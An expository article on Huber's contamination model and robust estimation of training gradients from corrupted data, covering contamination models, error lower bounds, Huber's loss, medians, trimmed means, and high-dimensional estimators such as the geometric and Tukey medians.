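# Huber's contamination model and the robust estimation of gradients from corrupted data

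## The contamination model and why gradients are means

Huber's contamination model describes a dataset in which most points come from the source a statistician wants to study and a small share come from somewhere else. Peter Huber introduced it in 1964 for the problem of locating the centre of a set of measurements, and it became a foundation of robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay near the truth when some of the data are wrong. Machine learning faces the same problem because much of it relies on averages. A typical learning algorithm computes a gradient for each training example, which is a vector pointing in the direction in which the model's error on that example rises fastest. It averages these gradients and moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction, so anyone who controls a few of the examples partly controls the average. Robust gradient estimation replaces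 the average with a procedure that a small share of bad examples cannot shift far.

A single corrupted example can ruin the average gradient. Suppose a model with one parameter w predicts y as wx, and the loss is half the squared error, so each example has the gradient x(wx − y). Training starts at w = 0 with 999 examples whose gradients average −2, so a step size of 0.1 would move w to 0.2. Someone then adds an example with x = 100 and y = −100,000. Its gradient is 10,000,000, which raises the average over all 1,000 examples to about 9,998, and the same step size moves w to about −1,000. Making y more negative would move w further, without limit. A crude sanity check would catch that example, but an attacker can also corrupt more examples less severely. If 950 examples have gradients of −2 and 50 have gradients of 40, the average is +0.1, and the model moves in the wrong direction although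 no single number looks absurd.

### The mixture

Write P for the clean distribution, the source of the good data, and Q for the outlier distribution, the source of the bad data. The contamination rate ε is the share of the data that does not come from P. Under Huber contamination the data are independent draws from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

In Huber's contamination model, each data point comes from Q with probability ε and from P otherwise. Points from P are inliers and points from Q are outliers. The learning algorithm receives both but does not see which distribution each point came from.

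This recipe makes assumptions that are easy to miss. The draws are independent, so the outliers cannot depend on one another or on the inliers. The number of outliers is random. With 1,000 points and ε = 0.05, it averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, and lies between 37 and 63 in roughly nineteen datasets out of twenty. Q can be any distribution, but it is fixed before the sampling starts. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026) points out that the choice of Q may depend on P, so the adversary can know the clean distribution but not which clean points will be drawn. The adversary also cannot delete clean points, so the inliers remain a random sample from P whatever Q is.

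The formula doesn't specify what causes the corruption. A broken sensor or a mislabelled batch of images fits it as well as an attacker does, so "adversary" is just a convenient word. Q may also overlap with P, in which case many outliers look like ordinary data. The formula also puts no restriction on P, which is a serious gap.

The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane, mentions two milder models of bad data. In one, random errors come from a known process, and an analyst can largely cancel them out. In the other, every data point has a small error, which raises only a question of numerical stability. Huber's model covers a case that neither of these does, where a few points are wrong by any amount for reasons nobody anticipated. Its guarantees are pessimistic because they have to hold for the worst possible Q.

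### An adversary who sees the sample

Strong contamination is harsher still. The adversary inspects all n points drawn from P, removes up to a share ε of them, and puts arbitrary points in their place. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) identifies two powers that this adversary has and a Huber adversary lacks: looking at the sample before choosing an attack, and modifying points instead of only adding them. An adversary can have either power, both, or neither, which gives four models.

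| Model | Sees the clean sample? | Can remove inliers? | With 1,000 points at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | No | No | About 950 honest draws from P and about 50 from a Q chosen in advance |
| General non-adaptive contamination | No | Yes | 1,000 independent draws from a version of P with 5 percent of its probability moved elsewhere |
| Adaptive additive contamination | Yes | No | 950 honest draws from P, then 50 points that the adversary places after looking |
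| Strong contamination | Yes | Yes | 1,000 honest draws from P, of which the adversary picks any 50 and overwrites them |

Suppose the 1,000 points are emails for training a spam filter, and 40 of them belong to a rare type of fraud. The strong adversary can replace all 40 and still have 10 replacements left. The training set then contains no evidence of this fraud, and no algorithm can recover it. The Huber adversary cannot do this, so about 38 of the fraud examples survive on average, and its best option is to outnumber them with about 50 forgeries that have contradictory labels. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives a purer example of the same attack. It considers distributions on the line in which a single point x has probability ε, no other point has positive probability, and the mean is also x. In clean data, the first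 value to repeat is the mean. A strong adversary can move the repeated points elsewhere, which removes the information needed to identify the mean.

Seeing the sample helps the adversary even without deletions. The mean of a clean sample always differs a little from the true mean by chance. An adversary who sees the sample will push the estimate further in the same direction, whereas one who chose Q beforehand will push in the opposite direction half the time.

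How much an adversary gains by seeing the sample depends on the task. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that an adversary who sees the sample is no more dangerous than the matching adversary who does not, provided the algorithm can collect enough extra data. The defence is to gather a much larger sample and run the original algorithm on a random subset of n points. The adversary has to corrupt the larger sample before knowing which points will be kept. The sample size in their general bound grows as n⁴, so an algorithm that needed 1,000 points could need on the order of a trillion. Some increase is unavoidable for at least one task, deciding whether the mean of a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution is zero. They cite a proof that n points suffice for this task against an adversary who adds outliers without seeing the sample,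 but about n^(4/3) are needed against one who sees it first.

Their theorem pairs each adaptive adversary with its own blind counterpart, so it connects strong contamination to the blind adversary who can move probability around, but not directly to Huber's, who can only add it. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) relate these two blind models for the task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. They show that blind replacement at rate ε requires, up to a constant factor, no more samples than Huber contamination at rate 2ε, and that letting the adversary see the data first requires only a slight further increase in ε.

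The same paper also shows that the number of samples needed can rise steeply when ε increases by a tiny fraction of its value, and that a test calibrated for an ε slightly below the true value can fail completely, however much data it gets. This is a weakness because many robust methods take ε as an input and practitioners seldom know it. The examples that show this sensitivity are specially constructed, however.

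Readers should check definitions before comparing theorems, because papers use the same names for different contamination models. Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust Statistics*, their notes on a lecture at MIT, define strong contamination as "also known as Huber contamination", but later list Huber's mixture separately as the weaker "additive mixture model". Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, call the mixture the "ε-contamination model", while the University of Washington lecture notes *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025) use "ε-contaminated" for blind replacement and "ε-corrupted" for strong contamination. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, call Huber's mixture an "ε-corrupted version" of the clean distribution.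 The important differences are whether the adversary sees the sample and whether inliers can be removed.

### When two clean distributions look the same

Since the coin that separates inliers from outliers is hidden, one and the same mixture can arise from different clean distributions. Making this precise takes a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

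TV(P₁, P₂) = max over events A of |P₁(A) − P₂(A)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. A coin that lands heads 50 percent of the time and one that lands heads 55 percent of the time are at distance 0.05. (General non-adaptive contamination has a neat description in these terms: the adversary may hand over draws from any distribution within distance ε of P.)

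Suppose a statistician knows that the clean coin is one of those two, with ε = 0.05. If it is the fair coin, the observed frequency of heads is 0.95 × 0.50 plus 0.05 times the share of heads under Q, so the adversary can set it anywhere between 0.475 and 0.525. If it is the 55 percent coin, the range is 0.5225 to 0.5725. Because these ranges overlap, the adversary can produce a frequency of 0.525 in both cases, by making every outlier heads when the clean coin is fair and 5 percent of the outliers heads when it is the other coin. The statistician then couldn't tell which coin was clean from any number of tosses. If the 55 percent coin were a 56 percent coin instead, its range would start at 0.532, above the fair coin's maximum of 0.525, and the statistician could identify the clean coin with enough tosses.

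The general rule is that an adversary can make two clean distributions look identical under Huber contamination exactly when

TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε/(1 − ε),

which for ε = 0.05 is about 0.0526.

If (1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ and (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂ are the same distribution, then P₁ − P₂ = (ε/(1 − ε))(Q₂ − Q₁). The probabilities of any event under Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most 1, so its probabilities under P₁ and P₂ differ by at most ε/(1 − ε).

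For the converse, let δ > 0 be the distance between P₁ and P₂. Where P₁ exceeds P₂, the excess has total mass δ. Let A be that excess rescaled into a distribution, and let B be the rescaled excess of P₂ over P₁, so that P₁ − P₂ = δ(A − B). An adversary facing P₁ draws outliers from B with probability s = δ(1 − ε)/ε, and an adversary facing P₂ draws them from A with the same probability. Otherwise, both draw from the same filler distribution. Each adversary adds what the other clean distribution has in excess, so the two mixtures coincide. This construction works as long as s is at most 1, which is the condition above. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves this half with a slightly different construction and leaves the other half as an exercise. If the adversary can also remove probability, the threshold rises to 2ε, because the adversary can move either distribution to the midpoint (P₁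 + P₂)/2.

This puts a lower bound on the error. If the means of the two clean distributions differ by Δ, any single estimate based on the common mixture misses at least one of them by Δ/2 or more. In the coin example, the error is at least 0.025. More data cannot help, since even perfect knowledge of the mixture would not identify which clean distribution it came from. In ordinary statistics, a good estimator converges to the truth as the sample grows, but Diakonikolas and Kane note that no estimator does so under contamination.

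The floor depends on which clean distributions are allowed. If every distribution is allowed, the floor is infinite. Moving 5 percent of the probability of any P₁ to a distant point M gives a distribution P₂ whose total variation distance from P₁ is at most 0.05. The two means differ by 0.05 times the distance from M to the mean of P₁, which can be arbitrarily large. Because Huber's formula places no restriction on P, a useful guarantee has to assume something about the clean data, most often a limit on their variance, which prevents a small share of the inliers from shifting the mean very far. The floor is then of order √ε, and for Gaussian data it drops to order ε.

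Sampling error adds to this floor. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, Chen and colleagues find that the best achievable squared error is of order d/n or ε², whichever is larger. With d = 1 and ε = 0.05, the two terms are equal at n = 400, ignoring constants. Below that sample size contamination adds little to the error, and far above it more data barely reduce the error.

### The breakdown point

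The breakdown point, an older measure of robustness, is the smallest contamination rate at which outliers can push an estimate arbitrarily far. It is 0 for the mean, because any positive share of outliers is enough. It is 1/2 for the median of data on a line, and no useful estimate of a centre can have a higher breakdown point. At ε = 1/2 the threshold ε/(1 − ε) equals 1, so the adversary can make any two distributions look the same. When most of the data is bad, an algorithm can still return a short list of candidate means, one of which is close to the truth, as Bahng and Zhang describe, but it cannot identify which one.

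The breakdown point is a rather blunt measure of quality. In d dimensions, the coordinate-wise median has the highest possible breakdown point, 1/2, but *Introduction to Robust Statistics* shows that its error on Gaussian data can reach the order of ε√d. With a million coordinates, √d is 1,000. The Tukey median is a point chosen so that every half-space containing it also contains as many data points as possible. It has a lower breakdown point of 1/3 when outliers are added to Gaussian data, but its error is of order ε in any dimension. Knowing only that the error is finite is of little use to someone training a model with millions of parameters. A bound on the error under Huber contamination is more informative, and Chen and colleagues show that it also implies a corresponding breakdown guarantee.

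### From the risk to its gradient

Training a model means choosing its parameters θ, a list of d numbers, so that a loss ℓ(θ; z) is small on examples z. The population risk is the expected loss on the clean distribution:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from P.

The expectation is taken over P, not the contaminated mixture. For example, the owner of a spam filter wants it to work on real mail and does not care how well it classifies an attacker's forgeries.

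Gradient descent lowers the risk by repeated small steps. From the current parameters θ it moves to θ − η∇R(θ), where ∇R(θ) is the gradient of the risk and η the step size. Nobody can compute ∇R(θ) directly, because nobody has P. What makes it estimable is that differentiation and averaging can trade places. If P puts probabilities p₁, p₂, … on a finite list of examples z₁, z₂, …, the risk is the weighted sum of the losses ℓ(θ; zᵢ) with weights pᵢ, and the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. For a continuous P the same exchange holds under a mild condition, namely that the gradients near θ stay below some bound that itself has a finite average. In either case

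∇R(θ) = E[∇ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from P.

The gradient of the risk is the mean of the per-example gradients. A step of gradient descent needs nothing else from the data, so taking a good step from corrupted data amounts to estimating the mean of a d-dimensional vector from corrupted data. Conversely, with the loss ½‖θ − z‖², the per-example gradient is θ − z, so an estimate of its mean gives an estimate of the mean of z. Robust gradient estimation is therefore at least as hard, in general, as robust mean estimation, and the same error floor applies.

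It remains to check that contaminated examples yield contaminated gradients of the same kind. Fix a value of θ and let g(z) = ∇ℓ(θ; z) be the map from an example to its gradient. When z comes from P, the vector g(z) has some distribution P_θ; when z comes from Q, it has some distribution Q_θ. For any set B of vectors, the probability that a contaminated example has its gradient in B is (1 − ε) times the probability of B under P_θ plus ε times its probability under Q_θ. The gradients are therefore independent draws from

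(1 − ε)P_θ + εQ_θ.

The gradients at θ also follow Huber's contamination model, with the same rate ε and a clean distribution whose mean is ∇R(θ). This is because each example, and therefore its gradient, is bad with probability ε. Strong contamination carries over too, since an adversary who replaces 50 of 1,000 examples changes at most 50 gradients.

The formula also shows why the plain average fails. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, notes that for one-dimensional data with a clean mean of zero, the mean of the mixture is ε times the mean of the outliers, which can take any value. For gradients, the average converges to (1 − ε)∇R(θ) plus ε times the mean gradient under Q. This is the gradient of a different risk, which treats samples from Q as legitimate data with weight ε. Ordinary training on contaminated data therefore minimises the wrong function without visibly failing.

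A robust mean estimator can replace the average. Its estimate stays within a bounded distance of the clean mean, whatever the outliers are. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) describes a family of existing gradient methods as applications of robust mean estimators. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, also cite work that uses such estimators as building blocks for learning from corrupted data.

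The substitution ignores that an outlier in gradient space must be the gradient of some actual example, which favours the defender. In linear regression with unrestricted inputs, this constraint hardly limits the attacker, who can reach practically any vector by choosing x and y. If the system bounds its inputs or the loss has bounded slope, the attacker can reach a smaller set of gradients, and the general guarantees are looser than necessary.

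However, the assumption that keeps the floor finite now has to hold for the gradients, which change with θ. In the model that predicts y as wx, if clean inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the true parameter is w*, and the labels carry independent noise of variance s², then the clean per-example gradients have variance 2(w − w*)² + s². Far from the solution, the clean gradients are therefore widely scattered, which makes outliers harder to distinguish from them and the estimate of ∇R worse.

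All of this holds when the parameter θ is chosen independently of the data. After one step, θ depends on the sample, including the outliers, so the gradients of the same examples at the new θ are no longer independent draws from any mixture. A proof must therefore either use fresh data for each step or bound the error for all θ simultaneously.

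## One dimension: the median and the smallest possible error

In a model with one parameter, each example's gradient is a single number. Estimating the mean of these numbers from contaminated data is close to the problem Huber studied in his 1964 paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*. His clean distribution is a Gaussian with unknown centre μ and standard deviation 1, and he wanted the estimate of μ that performs best against the worst outlier distribution Q.

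### Huber's loss

The mean of the data is the number m that minimises the sum of (xᵢ − m)², and the median minimises the sum of |xᵢ − m|. Squaring gives a distant point enormous weight. Absolute values avoid this but waste information when the data are clean: on Gaussian data the median needs about 57 percent more points than the mean to reach the same precision. Huber considered every estimate that minimises a sum of ρ(xᵢ − m) for some function ρ, and arrived at a compromise between the two:

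ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ c, and ρ(t) = c|t| − c²/2 if |t| > c.

The loss is quadratic near zero and linear beyond the cutoff c. Its derivative is t clipped to the range from −c to c, so the minimising m is the point at which the clipped deviations xᵢ − m add up to zero. A point 1,000 units from m therefore has as much influence as a point c units away. In the earlier example, where 950 gradients equal −2 and 50 equal 40, the mean is +0.1 and Huber's estimate with c = 1 is about −1.95. A very large c gives the mean, and as c shrinks to zero the estimate approaches the median.

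To choose c, Huber looked at the variance of the estimate. With n points and n large, this variance is V/n, where V is the average squared clipped deviation divided by the square of the share of points within c of the centre. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, works out the worst case. For the plain mean, V equals (1 − ε) plus ε times the average squared outlier, which has no upper limit. For Huber's loss, the worst Q places every outlier beyond the cutoff, where each adds c² to the numerator and nothing to the denominator, so V stays finite. The cutoff with the smallest worst-case V solves

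2φ(c)/c − 2Φ(−c) = ε/(1 − ε),

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ(x) is the probability that it gives to values below x. The solution is about 1.95 at ε = 0.01, 1.40 at ε = 0.05 and 1.14 at ε = 0.1. More contamination calls for earlier clipping.

At ε = 0.1, Huber's estimate has a worst-case V of 1.49, against 1.94 for the median. If the data are clean, Huber's estimate with the same cutoff has V = 1.08, which is about 8 percent above the mean's value of 1 and well below the median's 1.57.

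Huber also proved that no other choice of ρ has a smaller worst-case V. The proof uses a contaminated distribution whose density, when μ = 0, is (1 − ε)e^(−ρ(x))/√(2π), which is Gaussian in the middle and falls off exponentially beyond c. Huber's estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate for this distribution, meaning the m that makes the observed data most probable, and under standard conditions no asymptotically unbiased estimate has a smaller variance. The distribution is also a worst case for Huber's estimate, with V = 1.49 when ε = 0.1. Any other choice of ρ therefore has a V of at least 1.49 on this distribution, so its worst case cannot be smaller than Huber's.

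### Symmetric contamination hides the bias

This result assumes that Q is symmetric about μ. Outliers on the left then balance outliers on the right, so the estimate converges to μ and the outliers affect only its variance. But an adversary can put all the outliers on one side, which creates a bias, an error in a fixed direction that does not shrink as the sample grows.

Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated how this bias affects confidence intervals. They generated 10,000 samples for each combination of sample size and contamination rate, put every outlier at 4.0, and computed the usual 95 percent confidence interval around Huber's estimate with c = 1.345. At ε = 0.1, the interval contained the true centre 91 percent of the time with 20 points, 67 percent with 100 and 39 percent with 200. At ε = 0.2 with 200 points, it contained the centre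 0 percent of the time. Coverage fell with more data because the intervals narrowed, from an average length of 1.05 to 0.35 at ε = 0.1, while the bias stayed the same.

Huber's paper does treat one-sided contamination, and finds that the median is the best estimate in that case. Martin and Zamar (1986) remark in *Min-Max Bias Robust M-Estimates of Scale* that this result sits in a "somewhat neglected section" and that Huber played it down in favour of the theory of variance. For adversarial data, the median result is more relevant than the theory of variance. Fraiman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they looked for the shortest interval that keeps its 95 percent coverage against every Q, symmetric or not. More data reduces variance but not bias, so the best estimate moves towards the median as the sample grows. At ε = 0.1, the best cutoff drops from 0.79 with 20 points to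 0.34 with 500.

### The median and the trimmed mean

The median of n numbers is the middle one in sorted order, or the average of the middle two if n is even. The trimmed mean is the average of the numbers left after removing a fixed share α from each end of the sorted list. For the 1,000 gradients in the example above, the median and the 5 percent trimmed mean are both −2.

The median can be computed without knowing ε, while the trimmed mean requires at least a rough estimate of it, because its breakdown point is α. If outliers on one side make up more than a share α of the data, some remain after trimming, however far away they are. But the trimmed mean uses more of the data than the median does. *Robust Estimation*, a survey of the early literature, gives figures for a mild form of contamination that the statistician John Tukey studied. At ε = 0.1 the mean has an efficiency of about 70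 percent, meaning that the best method would need only about 70 percent as many points for the same accuracy, and it does worse than the median. The efficiency of a 6 percent trimmed mean stays above about 95 percent over the whole range of contamination rates.

A variant in Loh's 2023 slides splits the sample in two. It uses one half to set a lower and an upper cutoff, then moves any number in the other half outside the cutoffs to the nearer cutoff before averaging that half. The average is easier to analyse because the cutoffs come from separate data. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) proves a performance bound for a version of the trimmed mean in one dimension before extending it to vectors.

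### How far outliers can push the median

Let the clean distribution be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversary pushes the median to the right by placing all outliers to the right of it. If 100 of 1,000 points are outliers, the median, taken as the 500th smallest point, is the 500th smallest of the 900 inliers, so it sits at the 55.6th percentile of the clean data instead of the 50th.

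In general, with unlimited data, the median b of the mixture satisfies (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, because only inliers lie below it. Hence

b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. No Q does more damage, since any outlier to the left of b would pull the median back. The bias is about 0.013 at ε = 0.01, 0.14 at ε = 0.1 and 0.57 at ε = 0.3. For small ε it is close to 1.25ε, and it becomes infinite only as ε approaches 1/2. For clean data with standard deviation σ, multiply these values by σ.

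Outliers beyond b have the same effect on the median wherever they lie, so an outlier at 1 shifts it as much as an outlier at a million. Huber's estimate with the cutoff that minimises the worst-case variance at ε = 0.1 has a worst bias of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for the median.

### Why no estimate does better on Gaussian data

Two Gaussians with different centres show that the median's worst bias is the smallest possible. An adversary can make two clean distributions produce identical data when their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). Take Gaussians centred at −b and b, both with standard deviation 1. The right-hand one has the higher density at every positive number and the left-hand one at every negative number, so the event on which they differ most is "the number is positive". Its probability is Φ(b) under one and Φ(−b) under the other, which makes the distance 2Φ(b)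 − 1. The adversary therefore succeeds as long as

2Φ(b) − 1 ≤ ε/(1 − ε), or equivalently Φ(b) ≤ 1/(2(1 − ε)).

The largest b that satisfies this equals the worst bias of the median. At that value, the data look the same whether the clean mean is −b or b, so every estimate is off by at least b in one of the two cases. Loh proves the corresponding result for estimates that shift by a whenever all the data shift by a, and notes that the construction works for any symmetric clean distribution with a single peak.

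The outliers in this attack lie mostly within the range of the clean data. When the clean mean is −b, the adversary adds points where the Gaussian centred at b has higher density than the one centred at −b, in proportion to the difference. This difference is on the positive side and peaks about one standard deviation from the midpoint. At ε = 0.1, only about 1 percent of the outliers are more than three standard deviations from the midpoint, so deleting suspicious-looking points before averaging would leave nearly all of them in.

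With finite samples, sampling error adds to this bias. Diakonikolas and Kane note that on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to bring the median within a constant multiple of ε of the true mean, even under strong contamination.

### When only the variance is bounded

The median estimates the middle of a distribution, which equals the mean for a Gaussian but not in general. The distribution of gradients is often lopsided. In the model that predicts y as wx, suppose the labels have no noise and the inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The per-example gradient is (w − w*)x², where w* is the true parameter. The mean of x² is 1 and its median is about 0.45, so the median gradient is less than half the true one even without outliers. A 5 percent trimmed mean gives about 0.80 of the true gradient.

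Suppose then that the only thing known about the clean distribution is that its variance is at most σ². Imagine 1,000 gradients, 900 of which equal 0 and 100 of which equal some positive number M. At ε = 0.1 this dataset has two explanations:

- Every clean gradient is 0, and the adversary supplied the 100 gradients at M. The clean mean is 0.
- One clean gradient in nine equals M, so the 900 inliers consist of 800 zeros and 100 gradients at M, and the adversary supplied 100 zeros. The clean mean is M/9.

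Nothing in the data favours either explanation. The variance bound limits how large M can be. For a general contamination rate, the lopsided clean distribution gives M with probability p = ε/(1 − ε), so its variance is p(1 − p)M². Setting this equal to σ² gives M = σ/√(p(1 − p)), and the mean is

pM = σ√(p/(1 − p)) = σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)).

Any estimate is off by at least half the gap between the two means for one of the explanations. At ε = 0.1, M is about 3.2σ and the unavoidable error is about 0.18σ. At ε = 0.01, M is about 10σ and the error is about 0.05σ, four times the Gaussian value. Replacing the point mass at 0 with a clean distribution whose rare points are at −M doubles the gap and so doubles the bound, to 0.35σ and 0.10σ. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) states the same lower bound, of order σ√ε, for distributions with bounded variance.

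The trimmed mean's error has the same order as this lower bound. Suppose it drops a share 2ε of the data from each end. At most half of the points dropped from the top are outliers, so inliers larger than anything left in the sample make up at least a share ε of the data. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share σ²/t² of the inliers lie t or more from the clean mean, so every remaining point lies within about σ/√ε of it. A share ε of outliers at that distance moves the average by about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. Trimming also removes inliers, at most a share 4ε, and the variance bound limits the resulting shift to about 2σ√ε.

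However, trimming doesn't identify which gradients are corrupted. Given 900 gradients at 0 and 100 at M, a 10 percent trimmed mean returns 0 whether the gradients at M are corrupted or genuine. If they are genuine, trimming has discarded the only informative examples.

The procedure needs some margin because the number of outliers is random and sample quantiles fluctuate. *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression* (2023) gives a formula for the trimming level, which comes to 7.5 percent for 1,000 points, ε = 0.05 and 95 percent confidence. The paper's guarantee does not require a finite variance, so a user can run the same procedure without knowing how heavy the tails of the clean distribution are.

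### Why the tails decide the exponent

The argument with the point at M extends to stronger assumptions. Suppose that the k-th moment is bounded, meaning that the average of |x − μ|ᵏ over the clean distribution is at most σᵏ, for some k of at least 2. (With k = 2 this is the variance bound.) A larger k penalises distant points more heavily. A clean distribution that puts probability ε on a distant point M and the rest on 0 satisfies the bound as long as εMᵏ ≤ σᵏ, which allows M = σε^(−1/k). Its mean is

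εM = σε^(1 − 1/k).

The adversary can make this distribution look the same as a point mass at 0, so an error of half the distribution's mean is unavoidable. With four bounded moments the rate is ε^(3/4), and it approaches ε as the number of bounded moments, k, grows.

The rates in the table are in units of σ and omit constant factors. Because σ bounds a different moment in different rows, small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Sub-Gaussian distributions have tails that fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Diakonikolas and Kane give the rate for them.

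| Assumption about the clean data | Distance at which a share ε of inliers can lie | Unavoidable error | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance bounded (k = 2) | ε^(−1/2) | ε^(1/2) | 0.100 | 0.316 |
| Third moment bounded (k = 3) | ε^(−1/3) | ε^(2/3) | 0.046 | 0.215 |
| Fourth moment bounded (k = 4) | ε^(−1/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.178 |
| Sub-Gaussian | √log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.152 |
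| Exactly Gaussian, known variance | See below | ε | 0.010 | 0.100 |

In every row but the last, the error is the contamination rate multiplied by the distance at which rare inliers can lie. Outliers beyond that distance can be detected, because the clean distribution could not have produced so many points there. An outlier within that distance might be a rare inlier, so an estimator risks error whether it keeps the point or discards it. Heavy tails extend the distance, so each outlier can cause a larger error.

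The mean of exactly Gaussian data can be estimated with a smaller error than the sub-Gaussian rate because the assumption fixes the whole shape of the distribution. A sub-Gaussian distribution may have a small extra lump in one tail, which shifts its mean by about ε√log(1/ε). A Gaussian with known variance can't have such a lump, so its mean can change only if the entire curve shifts. To hide that shift, the adversary has to fill in the difference between the two curves about one standard deviation from the center, where each outlier moves the mean less than it would in the tail.

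The exponent also determines how much a defender gains by cleaning the data. Removing half of the outliers halves the smallest possible error for Gaussian data, but lowers it by only about 29 percent when only the variance is bounded. It is impossible to tell from the data alone which row applies, because a share ε of points in the tail may be genuine or planted. The assumption has to come from outside the sample, for instance from a known limit on the slope of the loss function.

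## Many dimensions: the filter algorithm

In one dimension, the median and the trimmed mean come within a constant factor of the smallest possible error. Both work by sorting numbers, but a gradient is a vector with one coordinate for every parameter of the model, and vectors have no obvious order. For decades, the fast methods for vectors had errors that grew with the square root of the dimension d, and the accurate ones took time exponential in d. In 2016, two groups of computer scientists published fast algorithms whose errors grew little or not at all with d. One of these, the filter, repeatedly looks for the direction in which the data vary most and removes points that are extreme along it.

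A simple attack shows the difficulty. Let the clean data follow a Gaussian in d = 400 dimensions with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction (identity covariance), and let ε = 0.1. The adversary puts every outlier at (1, 1, …, 1).

### One coordinate at a time

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. Under this attack, a tenth of the values in each coordinate equal 1, which is only one standard deviation above the mean and so not suspicious. They shift each median by 0.14, the most that outliers can shift a median in one dimension at ε = 0.1. The squared errors add up across the 400 coordinates, so the total error is √400 × 0.14, or about 2.8. In d dimensions it is 0.14√d.

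Sampling error is not the cause. The University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) bounds the probability that a single median misses by more than a given margin. This bound falls exponentially with the number of points, so a modest amount of extra data is enough to keep all 400 coordinates within the margin at once, with high probability. The bias remains, with the same sign in every coordinate.

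The plain mean moves by 0.1 in each coordinate, or 2.0 in total, so the coordinate-wise median does worse here than the mean. The median's advantage is that its error can't exceed 2.8, however far out the outliers lie.

### Outliers at an ordinary distance

Deleting points that lie too far from the centre and averaging the rest does not stop this attack either. The outliers have length √400 = 20. The squared length of a clean point is a sum of 400 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so nearly all clean points have lengths between 18 and 22. Any cutoff that keeps the clean points therefore keeps the outliers too. Diakonikolas and Kane describe this as the basic difficulty of the problem. Deleting distant points stops the crudest attacks, but an adversary who places outliers at distance √d can still shift the mean by about ε√d.

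Testing points individually can't solve this problem, because outliers that the adversary scatters in random directions at distance 20 look just like inliers. But these outliers barely affect the mean, because their effects mostly cancel. If 40,000 of 400,000 points were such outliers, they would move the mean by about 0.01. An algorithm therefore only has to deal with groups of outliers that shift the mean in the same direction.

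### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, whereas the mean has the smallest total *squared* distance. Each data point pulls on the geometric median with the same strength however far away it is, so an adversary gains nothing by sending an outlier to infinity. Convex optimisation can find it. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the geometric median of k clean points lies within about √(tr(Σ)/k) of its value for the whole distribution, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. This bound is of the same order as the sampling error of the mean.

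Its weakness is that in high dimensions the inliers resist the outliers only feebly. Consider a candidate point at distance t from the centre, on the line towards the outliers. The inliers surround the centre at distance 20 in directions nearly perpendicular to that line, so on average only a fraction t/√(400 + t²) of an inlier's pull is directed back towards the centre. The outliers pull the other way with full strength. The two sides balance when

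0.9 × t/√(400 + t²) = 0.1,

which gives t ≈ 2.2. The same calculation in d dimensions gives an error of about ε√d/√(1 − 2ε). Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, prove that the error of the geometric median on Gaussian data can indeed grow in proportion to ε√d.

### The Tukey median

The Tukey median avoids this growth by taking every direction into account. It is the point of greatest depth, where a point's depth is the smallest share of the data in any half-space containing it.

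Its accuracy on Gaussian data follows from a short argument. With unlimited data, every half-space containing the true mean includes at least half of the inliers, so the true mean has a depth of at least (1 − ε)/2, and the deepest point is at least as deep. Suppose the deepest point lies at distance t from the true mean. The half-space that begins there and extends away from the mean contains a share 1 − Φ(t) of the inliers and, at worst, all the outliers. Hence

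(1 − ε)(1 − Φ(t)) + ε ≥ (1 − ε)/2, or equivalently Φ(t) ≤ 1/2 + ε/(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.1 this gives t ≤ 0.28. The dimension does not appear in the argument. The bound becomes infinite at ε = 1/3, which matches the breakdown point.

The table compares the estimates under the attack with all outliers at (1, 1, …, 1), given unlimited data and ε = 0.1.

| Estimate | Error at d = 400 | Error at d = 1,000,000 | If the outliers move farther out |
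|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all points | 2.0 | 100 | Error grows without limit |
| Mean after deleting long points | 2.0 | 100 | The cutoff catches them |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.8 | 140 | No change |
| Geometric median | 2.2 | 112 | No change |
| Tukey median | At most 0.28 | At most 0.28 | Still at most 0.28 |

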